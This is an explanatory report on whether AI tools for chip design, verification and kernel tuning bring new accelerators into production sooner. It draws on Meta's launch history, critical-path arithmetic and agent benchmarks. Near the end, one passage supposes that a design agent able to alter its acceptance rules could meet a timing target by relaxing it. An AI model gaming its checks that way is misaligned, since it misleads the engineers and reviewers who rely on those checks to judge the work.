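# Whether AI that speeds up chip design and kernel tuning shortens the time from hardware delivery to production

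## What happens between a finished chip design and a working fleet

An accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic that AI models require. NVIDIA and AMD sell accelerators called GPUs, while Google and Meta also design their own, the TPU and MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator). A new accelerator does no useful work on the day it arrives. Engineers have to write software for it and show that it is reliable, and factories and installers have to turn a few samples into a fleet of many thousands. AI now helps with some of this work. Language models write the low-level programs that run on the chip, and other AI tools help engineers design and check the chip itself. Whether this help brings the chip into use sooner depends on which two dates one compares.

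"Delivery", the first of those dates, can mean the day a few samples arrive in a laboratory, the day finished racks reach a data centre, or general availability, when a supplier starts selling the product to ordinary customers. These dates can be far apart. Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* reports that the chip start-up has received its first silicon from the manufacturer TSMC but is still validating its first rack-scale product with customers. Microsoft's *Maia 200*, which announces an accelerator of that name, measures progress from the first chips. AI models ran on them within days of the first packaged part, and the first rack reached a data centre in less than half the time of comparable programmes. The "within days" figure covers only the time until models first ran, so it is not the time to production.

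"Production" is just as ambiguous. Meta's *The Need for Speed* (2025) reports that when the company's infrastructure engineers reviewed their hardware launches of 2019 to 2021, they found colleagues using "in production" to mean different things. A hardware engineer could reasonably mean that a machine boots reliably, has working drivers and has passed its tests. The teams that run the core systems also wanted monitoring and automated repair. An engineer working on advertising models also needed the job scheduler, data feeds and training software to work, and the models to run at the expected speed.

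Even a single model can take months to go from its first run on a new chip to production. *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes moving one of Meta's five most important recommendation models onto the company's MTIA 2i chip. Eight months passed between the first test and the production launch. In that time, the model's performance per unit of cost rose from 50% to 180% of what GPUs gave, while its developers made it several times more complex. Full volume, with every planned chip installed and busy, comes later still.

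### From architecture to tape-out

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides the life of a chip into thirteen stages. Many of them overlap, and a fault found late can send engineers back several stages, but the order is clear enough to follow one accelerator through them.

Planning and architecture come first and produce targets for speed, power and cost, along with a block diagram that fixes how much memory and how many arithmetic units the chip will have. These choices depend on a forecast of what AI models will need. Hardware often reaches production two years after the projections behind its design, according to Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026), and the models may have changed a good deal by then.

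In logic design, engineers write code that specifies what every register and data path does on each clock tick. To verify that this code does what the architects intended, they simulate the design on millions of generated inputs and prove some properties mathematically. Verification takes up to 70% of a project's effort, according to Wong and colleagues. It ends when the tests have covered enough of the design and no serious bug remains open. The team then freezes the logic.

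Physical layout turns the frozen logic into gates, gives each gate a place on the silicon and routes the wires between them. This step relies on the factory's rules and models, which must be mature by this point. After final checks on timing, power and manufacturability, the team sends the finished layout to the factory, a handover called the tape-out.

Software work starts well before tape-out. Programmers load the design onto an emulator, a large array of reprogrammable chips that behaves like the future accelerator but runs at around 50 MHz. This is roughly a thousand times faster than simulating the logic on an ordinary processor, and fast enough to boot Linux and test drivers. Real silicon is still much faster (MTIA 2i runs at 1.35 GHz).

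### From tape-out to a working fleet

The factory makes masks from the layout and then puts wafers through thousands of processing steps. Wong and colleagues give three to four months for fabrication in their list of stages, and eight to twelve weeks from tape-out to first silicon in their fuller description. A customer can shorten the wait by several weeks by paying for priority.

Bare silicon is too fragile to use, so the next step is packaging. On a modern accelerator, this means mounting one or more pieces of silicon next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that holds a model's data. Meta's MTIA 300, for example, combines a compute chip, two network chips and several memory stacks. The designer has to reserve both the memory and the packaging capacity early. Packaging produces the first engineering samples, which are working chips used only for testing.

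Bring-up is the work of getting such a chip to start, then run correctly, then run real models well. Engineers put samples on test boards, probe their signals and work around faults by changing the firmware, the lowest layer of software. Faults they can't work around have to be fixed in the silicon. The first version of the silicon is labeled A0, and each numbered revision is called a stepping. A small fix that changes only some of the metal wiring produces A1, while a larger one produces B0 and usually needs a full set of new masks after another round of design and verification. Either fix requires a respin, another trip through the factory that adds months to the schedule. A0 silicon rarely goes into production, so most teams allow time for more than one stepping.

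During this period, programmers also write and tune kernels, the small programs that run a model's mathematics on the chip. They can start on an emulator or simulator, but they need physical chips to measure how fast the kernels actually run.

Qualification tests whether the hardware is reliable enough to make and run in volume. In one common test, chips run hotter than normal for several days so that weak ones fail early. Answering some questions takes far more hardware than a laboratory holds. The designers of MTIA 2i did not know how often its cheaper type of memory would corrupt data, so they left open whether to switch on error correction. Coburn and colleagues report that 24% of an initial 1,700 servers showed memory errors. Meta switched on error correction, which reduced throughput by 10–15%.

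Chips then go onto boards, boards into servers and servers into racks, and these need testing too. Meta tests a new server in three phases, called engineering, design and production validation. In the last phase, product teams run their complete software on the machines and can block the release. Meta's ZionEX servers, built around an NVIDIA GPU, were sound hardware that factories could make in quantity, but product teams had little use for them until the surrounding network, storage and data feeds were running. Reusing designs makes installation easier. The MTIA 400, 450 and 500 share one chassis, rack and network design, so a new generation fits into the space of the old one.

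The production ramp is the increase from the first installed units to full volume. It depends on the factory's output, the share of chips that work, and how quickly data centres can take racks. Engineers keep finding faults during the ramp. In 2024, a stress test at Meta exposed a deadlock in MTIA 2i that could cut a chip off from its server, and engineers found the same problem in about 0.1% of the production servers running certain models. They fixed it with a firmware update, without a respin.

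### What a kernel is, and why it does not travel

A model is a long sequence of mathematical steps, or operators, such as matrix multiplication or sorting. A kernel is a low-level program that carries out one or more operators on a particular chip.

The matrices of a large model do not fit in the fast memory on the chip, so they are stored in HBM. The chip can multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them from HBM, so a matrix multiplication kernel cuts each matrix into tiles. It brings a pair of tiles onto the chip, multiplies them, adds the result to a running total and fetches the next pair.

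On Amazon's Trainium accelerator, a kernel that fetches a new pair of matrix blocks for every multiplication leaves the multiplication unit idle more than half the time, according to figures in AWS's tutorial *Matrix multiplication*. The unit takes at most 128 × 128 numbers from one matrix and 128 × 512 from the other. At two bytes per number, such a pair takes up 160 KB, and multiplying it takes about 16 million operations. That is 102 operations per byte fetched, while the unit needs 222 to stay busy.

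A better kernel fetches larger blocks and uses each number many times before discarding it. With a block of 2,048 × 1,024 numbers from one matrix and 1,024 × 1,024 from the other, the ratio rises to 683 operations per byte, three times what the unit needs. The two blocks take up 6 MB, and for matrices of up to 8,192 rows the results add at most 16 MB, so everything fits in the 24 MB of on-chip memory. Much larger blocks would not fit, and the kernel would slow down again.

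Both kernels compute the same product, but only the second uses the chip well. The effect also occurs on hardware other than Amazon's. JAX's *Writing high-performance matrix multiplication kernels for Blackwell* presents seven versions of a kernel for one multiplication on Blackwell, a recent generation of NVIDIA GPUs. The simplest uses 37.62% of the GPU's matrix-unit capacity, and the last uses 69.44%.

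The right choices depend on the chip. Trainium has one 24 MB store for data and, according to AWS's *Trainium/Inferentia2 Architecture Guide for NKI*, a separate 2 MB buffer for running totals. MTIA 2i has 64 small processors, each with 384 KB of its own memory, and a shared store of 256 MB. The larger block in the Trainium example takes 4 MB, more than ten times what one of those processors can hold locally. A programmer therefore has to divide the work differently for MTIA 2i, and specify how data move between the processors and when each waits for another. Standard Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, cannot express this, according to the research paper *KernelEvolve* (2025), so Meta extended the language.

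Code written for one chip may also fail outright on another. MTIA, for example, reads and writes memory only at addresses aligned to 32 bytes, and an operation that breaks this rule fails even if the kernel's mathematics is correct (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025, *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs*).

Kernels may need to be redesigned even between chips from the same maker. FlashAttention is a well-known kernel for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another. Its third version was written for NVIDIA's Hopper chips, and the fourth version outperforms it on Blackwell, the next generation. *GPU-Tile-Sim* (2026) attributes part of the difference to how the older kernel links two stages of the calculation, which interrupts the flow of work to the matrix units. The consumer and data-centre versions of Blackwell also differ. The data-centre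 chip has a special memory for intermediate results, and *MpFA* (2026) notes that attention kernels for the consumer chip need a redesign to exploit it fully.

A company that runs many models on several kinds of chip therefore needs a large number of kernels. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), an engineering post about the system in the research paper, reports thousands of combinations of hardware, model and operator. If an operator has no kernel for the new chip, its work either goes back to the server's CPU, which adds delay, or runs through generic code that leaves much of the accelerator's capacity unused.

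### Four intervals, and where AI can act on them

Four intervals cover the whole schedule. Production readiness here means that the chip runs the operator's intended workloads at the required speed and reliability.

| Interval | Ends when | AI-written kernels | AI-assisted design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design to tape-out | the factory receives the layout | can give designers early feedback | can act directly |
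| Tape-out to first samples | packaged chips reach the laboratory | no effect on its length | no effect on its length |
| First samples to production readiness | the intended workloads run well enough | can act directly | can prevent a respin |
| Readiness to full volume | the planned fleet is installed and working | little effect on its length | little effect, except through designs that are easier to make |

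A company that buys its accelerators sees only part of this process. Meta's measure, time to production, starts when the supplier makes an accelerator generally available, long after the supplier has finished with its own first samples. Meta also receives engineering samples before that date, but the measure doesn't include its work on them.

AI-written kernels mainly affect the time from first samples to production readiness, because that is when missing or slow kernels can delay a chip. They can also help earlier in the schedule. Hammond and colleagues built their kernel-writing system to run on a simulator of future MTIA chips as well as on existing chips, so that hardware and compiler engineers can learn of problems before tape-out, while the design can still change. Writing kernels while the factory makes the wafers leaves less to do once samples arrive, but it doesn't shorten the time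 needed to make the wafers.

AI-assisted design affects the time before tape-out, and it can also shorten or lengthen later stages. If better verification catches a fault that would have forced a respin, it saves an entire factory run between first samples and production readiness. If a team uses the same tools to reach tape-out a month earlier but leaves such a fault in the logic, the respin will take up that month and probably more.

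During the ramp, the number of working chips depends on wafers, memory, packaging and data-centre space. Faster kernels do not increase the supply of any of these, so they do not bring forward the date of full volume. They do get more work out of each installed chip, which an operator may value as much as extra hardware.

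## How to measure time to production and find what sets it

Meta cut its time to production from about 20 months to one over three AI platforms. In its May 2025 account, Meta credits no AI tool for the change. Racks of ZionEX, the server Meta built around NVIDIA's A100 GPU, went into production about 20 months after the A100 became generally available. Grand Teton, the next platform, used NVIDIA's H100 and took four months. Artemis, a programme for one of Meta's own MTIA chips, took one month.

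Meta attributes the improvement to changes in how its teams planned and tested. The papers on AI systems that write operators for MTIA came out in 2025, after all three platforms had entered service. This makes Meta's history a useful baseline. Anyone who claims that AI shortened a schedule by months has to show that better planning doesn't explain the reduction.

### Why Meta could not use the ZionEX racks it had

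For more than a decade, Meta let other companies try new hardware first and then quickly adopted whatever had worked. This was sensible while hardware changed slowly and Meta's software ran on almost any server. But by 2021, a markedly different generation of AI hardware appeared every nine to twelve months, so a 20-month delay put Meta roughly two generations behind. The largest AI models also needed careful tuning for the specific chip they ran on.

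ZionEX also needed a lot of supporting equipment. Training a large recommendation model takes many servers working together, and *Software-Hardware Co-design for Fast and Scalable Training of Deep Learning Recommendation Models* (2021) describes how Meta connected them with a dedicated back-end network, forming a cluster that can grow to many thousands of machines. The CPUs inside each server only set up batches of data and direct the training run, and a separate data-ingestion service has to supply the data fast enough to keep the GPUs busy. Without the network and the ingestion service, a rack that had passed its hardware tests still could not train a production model.

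Meta also switched from asynchronous training, in which machines update a shared model without waiting for one another, to synchronous training on GPUs. In synchronous training, all the machines must finish a step and combine their results before any of them starts the next, so one faulty machine can hold up the whole job. Once ZionEX was running, training jobs frequently failed, stalled or gave inconsistent performance. Faster kernels would have done little to fix these problems, which engineers had few tools to diagnose.

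### What Meta changed

Meta's first change was to define "in production." It divided each launch into as many as six areas of readiness, each with its own definition of finished, and counted a platform as ready only when every area had passed. The overall goal was for Meta's five most important product groups to run their production workloads at the speed and reliability they expected. This definition added work, but it also put the missing pieces on the plan from the start, and each area could move forward without waiting for the others.

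Meta gave the product teams their power to block a release as part of this overhaul. In earlier launches, infrastructure engineers often ran the final tests themselves, on bare machines and sometimes with different training software from what the product teams used. A platform could pass those tests and still fail to run an advertising model properly. The veto covered both design validation and production validation. In return, product teams had to assign engineers to choose the test workloads and review the results.

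Meta also moved as much work on tools and software as it could from production validation, the last phase, into design validation. This unfinished work had filled the last phase and left little time for the product teams' tests. Engineers can still change the hardware if they find a fault during design validation. For instance, if signals weaken as they cross a circuit board, engineers can add chips that restore them before the next boards are made. If they find the problem in the last phase, they may have to accept a slower machine.

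Software teams also stopped waiting for final-quality servers. Meta separated hardware revisions from the phases of the wider project, so programmers could work on early builds while hardware engineers corrected them. A small group installed new engineering samples and firmware within hours of receiving them and immediately ran real workloads. The extra running time let engineers find faults and tune performance across the whole system before launch.

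Each team had also been adding a safety margin to its estimates, because nobody wants to be the one who delays a large project. Across dozens of teams the margins added up, and the work probably expanded to fill them. Meta asked for estimates with no margin and gave the programme's leaders a single reserve to allocate. A shared reserve can be smaller than the sum of the teams' separate margins because the teams are unlikely to all run late at once.

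Meta knew its schedules were longer than necessary because other companies were putting the same generations of hardware into production more than a year sooner, and in one case about 20 months sooner. If that case was the A100, the competitor was in production around the date of general availability, so the hardware didn't require most of Meta's 20 months.

For Grand Teton, Meta entered every work item and its dependencies into a project-management tool. A launch can have tens of thousands of work items. The tool showed which chain of tasks set the finish date, and managers shortened that chain by adding people, separating tasks that did not need to wait for each other, and questioning long estimates. They repeated this until it saved little more time. When a task ran late, managers could also see whether the delay would affect the launch.

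Parallel work needs enough hardware to run on. Meta roughly estimates the server time a launch requires by multiplying the number of servers each task needs by how long it needs them, then adding up the results. A hypothetical launch that needs 1,200 server-weeks would occupy 100 servers for twelve weeks or 300 servers for four. If the deadline is fixed and there are too few servers, teams have to drop some of the work. Artemis needed more server time than a platform built on purchased GPUs because its teams also had to test the chip and develop firmware that a supplier would normally provide.

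Meta does not say how many months each change saved, but it says the approach takes a lot of engineering time. It also says that almost none of the approach was new. A Meta slide deck from about 2018 had already described it in detail.

### How far the comparison holds

The drop from 20 months to four is the better evidence, because both platforms used purchased NVIDIA GPUs and both intervals started at general availability. But ZionEX was Meta's first training server designed for its new back-end network, and Meta launched it during the pandemic, when parts were scarce and engineers could not visit suppliers. Grand Teton came after Meta had learned to run GPU clusters. It had more memory, network bandwidth and computing capacity than ZionEX, and NVIDIA worked with Meta on the design (NVIDIA, 2022). Some of the 16-month reduction would probably have happened without any change in process.

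Artemis is even harder to compare. The Decoder's *Meta plans to deploy its Artemis AI chip this year*, which relays a Reuters report, identifies it as Meta's second-generation inference chip, which Coburn and colleagues call MTIA 2i. An inference chip runs models that have already been trained, whereas ZionEX was for training them. Meta also designed Artemis to be compatible with code for its predecessor, which, according to Meta (2024), let the chip run the company's traffic within days.

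The start date differs as well. Meta does not sell MTIA chips, and it does not explain which date it used in place of general availability. In its 2024 announcement of the same chip, Meta reported under nine months from first silicon to production models running in 16 regions. Coburn and colleagues report eight months for moving one important model onto the chip. These figures do not contradict one another, since they start and end at different events. For the same reason, comparing Artemis's one month with Grand Teton's four does not show that the work went four times as fast.

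Work done before general availability, which the measure leaves out, can distort comparisons even between purchased platforms. AMD reports that Meta has early access to Helios, AMD's rack-scale system, and that engineers from both companies are testing it side by side. They started early because decisions about power, cooling, memory and software can't wait until final qualification. If Meta does three months of this work before Helios goes on sale, its time to production can fall by three months even though no task takes less time. Meta benefits because it can use the hardware sooner after buying it, but the shorter time isn't evidence that anyone worked faster.

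Finally, Meta is judging its own performance here, and a later internal memo is less flattering. According to the memo, which Reuters reviewed (Paul, Cherney and Nellis, *Meta to put AI chip into production in September*, 2026), adopting the latest GPUs "has been a heavy lift, and it has cost us time." So the new process did not make every later launch quick. The memo also describes a newer MTIA chip, code-named Iris. Six weeks of testing found no major problems with it. "Production" in the article's headline means manufacturing, so the six weeks are not a time to production and should not be compared with the one month for Artemis.

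### The longest track sets the date

Meta mapped the work on Grand Teton to find the critical path. *Ten Best Practices*, part of a scheduling guide from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines this as the longest path through a project's sequence of activities. This path determines the earliest date the project can finish.

The rule holds because a task can start only when every task it depends on has finished. If several tracks of work run in parallel and a final stage needs all of them, the project takes as long as the longest track plus the final stage.

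A hypothetical launch has three parallel tracks. Engineers need five months to write and tune the kernels, four months to qualify the hardware and three months to install it. Then they need one month to test everything together. The launch takes 5 + 1 = 6 months.

Now suppose an AI system makes the kernel work ten times faster, so that it takes half a month. Qualification still takes four months and is now the longest track, so the launch takes 4 + 1 = 5 months. The tenfold speedup on the largest task has shortened the schedule by one month, or 17%, and a hundredfold speedup would shorten it no further.

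| Invented case | Kernels | Qualification | Installation | Joint testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 months | 4 months | 3 months | 1 month | 6 months |
| Kernel work 1.25 times faster | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Kernel work 10 times faster | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Qualification twice as fast, kernel work unchanged | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Kernel work 10 times faster, qualification twice as fast | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

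The second row of the table may be the most useful for a forecaster. Making kernel work just 1.25 times faster cuts it from 5 months to 4, the same as qualification, and saves a month. A greater speedup saves no more time, because speeding up the longest track can save at most the gap between it and the next-longest. To estimate an AI tool's effect on a launch date, a forecaster therefore needs to know that gap, and needs the exact speedup only if it is too small to close the gap.

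Joint testing is different because every track leads into it and no other work runs in parallel. Saving a week there brings the launch forward by a week, whichever track is longest. An AI system that helped engineers find the cause of failures in joint testing could therefore bring the launch forward more than a much larger speedup in writing kernels. But if AI-written kernels contain errors that appear only when the whole system runs, joint testing will take longer, and an extra month there would cancel a month saved earlier.

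The benefit of AI also depends on how well the project was organised beforehand, so a badly organised company can report a large saving that a well-organised competitor would not get from the same tool. If the same invented team did everything in sequence, the launch would take 5 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 13 months. Making kernel work ten times faster would cut that to 8.5 months, a saving of 4.5 months, compared with one month when the tracks run in parallel. Running the tracks in parallel without AI would save seven months.

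A shortage of test hardware can have a similar effect, because tasks that look parallel on a chart may be waiting for the same machines. Suppose there are too few servers to do kernel work and qualification at the same time. The two tasks then take nine months in total, and the launch takes ten. Faster kernel work frees the servers for qualification sooner and cuts the launch to 5.5 months, provided the AI system does not use up the freed time by testing many more versions of each kernel.

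The durations in a real plan are estimates, and some are much less certain than others. GAO's *Critical Path Management* warns that once a project's managers take risks into account, the path most likely to delay it may not be the longest one on the plan. Suppose that qualification in the example usually takes four months but has a one-in-four chance of finding a fault and taking eight. The tenfold kernel speedup still saves a month in three cases out of four. In the fourth it saves nothing, because the launch takes nine months either way. The average saving is about three weeks.

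Uncertainty can also make AI more valuable than the plan suggests. Suppose instead that qualification reliably takes four months, while kernel work should take three but has a one-in-four chance of taking eight. Kernel work is not on the planned critical path, so speeding it up saves no time if the plan holds. But if it takes eight months, it delays the launch by four, and a tenfold speedup would remove that delay. The average saving is one month per launch, although three launches in four would save nothing.

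### Checking a claimed saving

Four questions cover most of the reasons that speeding up a task might not lead to an earlier launch. A recent Microsoft claim shows why the first two matter.

1. Which dates does the interval run between? Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that it had cut "dock-to-live" times for new GPUs in its largest regions by nearly 50% over the fiscal year. The name suggests an interval that starts when hardware arrives at a data centre, which may be long after the supplier put it on sale. It can't be compared with Meta's time to production. Microsoft also gave no number of days, and halving a wait of two weeks is a very different achievement from halving one of six months.

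2. What is the baseline? One quarter earlier, Microsoft had put the reduction in the same measure at nearly 20% "since the beginning of the year". Both figures may be correct, since they can start from different months and they end in different quarters. A baseline can also be unusually bad, as Meta's was with ZionEX. The best comparison is with a similar platform that the same company launched after it had fixed its planning but before it used the AI tool. Failing that, one should ask what else changed between the two launches. Microsoft did not name a cause for its reduction, so the figure can't count as an effect of AI.

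3. Was the task on the critical path? The best evidence is the schedule itself, with its dependencies. GAO's *Best Practice 6* suggests checking that the path runs without a break from the current date to the milestone, that no activity lacks its links to the others, and that no unexplained fixed date is really setting the finish. Outsiders rarely see such a schedule, but they can ask what the team was waiting for in the last weeks before launch. If the kernels were ready and the team was waiting for network equipment, faster kernel work did not bring the date forward.

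4. What became the longest track afterwards, and how long was it? Tasks finish early or late and the critical path moves, which is why GAO advises managers to recalculate it after every update. The answer also allows a check on the arithmetic. In the invented launch, the kernel team could truthfully report that it had saved 4.5 months of work, but qualification would still take four months and the launch would come only one month sooner.

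## Shortening design and verification before tape-out

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that bringing a leading-edge chip to market costs more than $400 million and takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months. Meta measures time to production from the supplier's general availability to its own production use, so for a GPU that Meta buys, this work is over before the measurement begins. AI tools can help a great deal with design, because a computer can test designers' code and layouts without waiting for a factory.

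### What AI does at each stage

Architects choose a chip's memory sizes, data paths and arithmetic units by simulating many combinations. AI can run this search too, because each simulation returns a score for speed, power and area. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) argues that an automated system could evaluate thousands of candidates in weeks, while a human team would need months or years. Architects could then design for the AI models people are using now, instead of guessing what models will need two years later. No shipped accelerator yet supports this prediction.

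In logic design, a language model turns a written specification into the chip's logic code, called register-transfer-level (RTL) code. It can also modify existing RTL. In *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave an agent, a language model that runs tools and acts on the results, detailed instructions for a new network-switch feature. The feature adds up numbers from several machines as they pass through the switch, which speeds up large-model training. The agent needed about four hours, judging by the relative runtimes in the paper.

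There is even more work for AI to do in verification. At their peak, chip projects employ about 14 verification engineers for every 12 designers, and the designers spend half their own time on verification, according to survey figures in Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026), *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*. Language models write tests, find the source of bugs and suggest repairs. They also write assertions, which are rules the design must never break, such as "every request gets a reply". Conventional simulators and proof tools still check the results. *AgentDV* (2026) reports that its agent takes about 150 seconds and $0.11 to write and run a set of tests for a small design that fits in one file.

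In physical layout, AI can place the largest blocks on the chip or operate the whole series of layout tools. *OpenLayout* (2026) uses five agents that plan the layout, run the tools, read the logs, fix errors and improve the result until it meets the timing targets and the factory's rules.

AI also redesigns arithmetic circuits. An accelerator contains thousands of copies of these circuits, so a small area saving in each one adds up. OpenAI reports such savings for its Jalapeño accelerator. The agent in *Design Conductor 2.0* designed an adder that ran at 896 MHz on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can rewire after manufacture. The adder was faster than the FPGA maker's own, though slightly larger. The agent spent most of its effort testing it, with 918,000 test inputs. Better arithmetic circuits improve the chip, but they bring tape-out forward only if engineers would otherwise have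 spent time designing the same circuits by hand.

### From a requirement to an accepted design

Krishna and colleagues' first experiment shows how an agent works through these stages. They gave the agent a 219-word description of a simple processor called VerCore, along with Spike, a simulator for this type of processor that served as the reference for correct behaviour.

The agent first wrote a design proposal. A subagent reviewed the plan for the multiplier by tracing instructions through the processor one clock cycle at a time, and raised two major concerns. The agent then wrote each module with a test for it, and corrected the module until it passed.

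The agent then tested the whole processor by running the same program on the simulated VerCore and on Spike, then comparing what each wrote to its registers. In one run, VerCore wrote to the wrong register. The agent converted the simulator's record of signals into a table and traced the fault to a jump instruction. VerCore had already fetched the instruction after the jump and failed to discard it. The agent proposed and applied a fix, then reran the test.

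Once all the test programs matched Spike, the agent worked on speed. Synthesis software turned the RTL into gates, and after layout a timing report listed the signal paths that were too slow. The agent rewrote the RTL to shorten those paths and ran the tools again. It completed layouts for several versions of the processor before choosing one.

The whole process took 12 hours. VerCore reached 1.48 GHz, short of the 1.6 GHz target, and performed about as well as a budget Intel processor from 2011. The layout was for an academic model of a 7 nm process, so no factory could make the chip without further work.

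Two months later, the team reported that the improved system had spent 80 hours designing VerTQ, a block that computes attention on compressed data and contains 5,129 floating-point units. The agent simulated it with all 36 layers of a small language model, but with only 64 tokens of text, because there were too few servers to run more. Verification and meeting the timing target used the most computing. Krishna and colleagues found that human review was now the main bottleneck.

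In these experiments, the agent's own tests largely determined when the design was finished. *AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder standard. Its agents write the RTL for language-model accelerators and can use public tests while they work. When an agent submits its design, the evaluator freezes it and runs new tests with different data, resets and memory delays. The design must match a reference in every output and every stored value, and it must also pass synthesis.

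Stored values matter because a fault can stay hidden in them for some time. In a small example that the researchers built with a deliberate fault, the stored data was wrong from step 2, but the chip's chosen word was correct until step 6. A test of only the first five words would have missed the fault.

Acceptance of the agents' designs rose by 25 to 47 percentage points when the public tests identified the first incorrect stored value instead of reporting only incorrect outputs. Agent time per accepted design fell from 13.4 hours to 6.5. Tool speed was still a limit, since one full round of validation and synthesis on a 24-layer model took 162 minutes.

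Wang and colleagues retested 69 of the accepted designs under new conditions, and 45 failed. If a team had sent all 69 to a factory after the first round of acceptance tests, about two-thirds would have had a fault in the silicon. More than a third of attempts to speed up a correct design also failed to produce a correct one.

### Agents fix known bugs better than they find unknown ones

*HWE-Bench* (Cui, Hou et al., 2026) contains 417 real bugs from six open-source chip projects. Agents received a description of each bug and the project's full code, and had to write a fix that passed a simulation test. The best agent, which used GPT-5.4, fixed 70.7%. It fixed more than 90% on three of the smaller projects, but only 64% on OpenTitan, the largest. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so current ones probably do better.

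Finding bugs is harder than repairing known ones, because nobody tells the agent what to look for. *CLOSER-Bench* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two tasks on the same circuit. All three agents repaired two known faults. Each agent then had to write tests that would catch 17 hidden faults. One caught them all in under 11 minutes, another caught only one, and the third reported errors in a correct circuit. Each agent tried the second task only once, so the results are weak evidence of which agent is best, but they show that success at repair doesn't guarantee success at verification.

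*DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test of verification. On each of 95 tasks, an agent reads a specification and builds a complete set of tests, including a reference model that predicts what the circuit should do. *DVBench* then runs these tests on a correct circuit and ten faulty versions, and measures coverage, the share of the circuit that the tests exercise. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex, met every requirement on 20 tasks, or 21%.

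| Requirement | Tasks passed, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| The tests compile | 95 |
| They accept the correct circuit | 90 |
| The reference model is exact | 67 |
| They catch all ten faulty versions | 53 |
| They reach 90% on all four coverage measures | 35 |
| All of the above | 20 |

The tests nearly always ran but often missed bugs. The researchers examined 50 failed attempts from an earlier round and attributed 70% to insufficient testing. One circuit was supposed to accept network packets with a particular type number. The agent tried several wrong numbers, but none that differed from the correct one only in the last bit, so its tests couldn't catch a version of the circuit with that bit wrong.

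The 21% probably understates how much these agents could help an engineer. The agents spent an average of 16 minutes on each task, couldn't see the circuit's code and received no coverage report before submitting. An engineer with the code and a coverage report could ask the agent to fill the gaps in coverage. The result does show that a team can't yet leave verification to an agent without checking its work.

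### The dispute over Google's chip layouts

Google's work on layout is the best-known case of AI in chip design, and researchers have argued about it for years. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced the method, which Google later named AlphaChip, and a version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2021. AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. It places the large blocks of a circuit, mostly memories, on a grid one at a time. Other software then positions the small cells and calculates a penalty from the wire length, density and congestion. AlphaChip receives a higher reward when the penalty is lower.

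The *Nature* paper claimed that AlphaChip could match or beat human layouts in under six hours. The human layouts used for comparison in the 2020 paper had taken a design team several weeks.

In 2022, a group inside Google argued that simulated annealing, a much older method based on random changes, did better. Google declined to publish that study. Academic researchers reached similar conclusions in 2023. *Nature* opened an investigation that year and published an addendum in 2024, which the Google team regards as upholding its work.

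Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, objected that the academic team had run the method improperly by skipping the pre-training in which AlphaChip learns from earlier circuits, using a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, stopping training too early and testing on older chip technologies. On one open-source processor, AlphaChip needed 48 hours without pre-training to approach the results it could produce in six hours with it.

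The academic team has since addressed most of these objections. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023; revised November 2025) starts from the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024. The team used about ten times as many experience-collecting processes as before, trained for twice the suggested number of rounds and added 7 nm test circuits. Simulated annealing and human experts still did better than AlphaChip while using much less computing. The team could not fully reproduce Google's original results because Google had not released all the code and data.

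Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean helped create AlphaChip, and Kahng was the senior author of a competing method.

Google has also used AlphaChip layouts in its products. Goldie and colleagues list 10 in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, a later TPU. This use is good evidence that AlphaChip produces layouts fit for manufacture. Goldie and colleagues add that the TPU team took a long time to trust the method, even after its layouts scored better than human ones. On public test circuits, however, Cheng and colleagues have the stronger case. They argue that older methods work at least as well there.

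The dispute doesn't settle how much time AlphaChip saves on a chip project. Cutting several weeks of work to six hours would help if the rest of the team were waiting for the layout, but the list of TPU layouts doesn't show how much earlier any TPU reached tape-out. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that AlphaChip needs many attempts to learn, and proposes learning from expert layouts what makes a layout good.

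### Why a 50-fold speedup may save little time

Companies that sell design software report much larger gains. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Zihao Wang, 2026) collects several of these claims. Synopsys reports reaching validated RTL up to 50 times faster in one demonstrated workflow. Cadence reports productivity gains of up to ten times on selected tasks, and says one round of RTL validation fell from five weeks to less than a day.

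These are the vendors' figures for tasks they selected, and they don't measure the time it takes to deliver a chip. In a hypothetical project where every task runs in sequence and the Synopsys workflow takes 10% of the schedule, making the workflow 50 times faster would shorten the project by 9.8%. If the workflow were not on the critical path, the speedup would not shorten the project at all.

The next team also has to be able to use the result. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reviews 115 systems that use agents for chip design. It notes that work can pass an agent's own checks and still fail at the next stage, for example because it relies on an outdated timing constraints file.

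For this reason, Wang argues that engineers should measure the time until a change is accepted rather than the time until AI has written it. The clock starts when someone requests the change and the acceptance rules are in place. It stops when the design has passed every required check and received any required human approval. The agent must not be able to alter those rules, or it could meet a timing target by relaxing it.

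Wang illustrates the argument with a simple model in which writing a change takes 20 units of time, coordination and review take 10, and verification takes 70, for a total of 100. If AI writes the change 20 times faster, the total falls only to 81, so the whole process is 1.23 times as fast. Even if AI wrote the change instantly, the total would be 80.

Reusing earlier test results could save more. A small change to one part of a chip may leave test results for other parts valid. The time for the whole process is then

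*T* = *G*/*s* + *H* + *O* + Λ*V*

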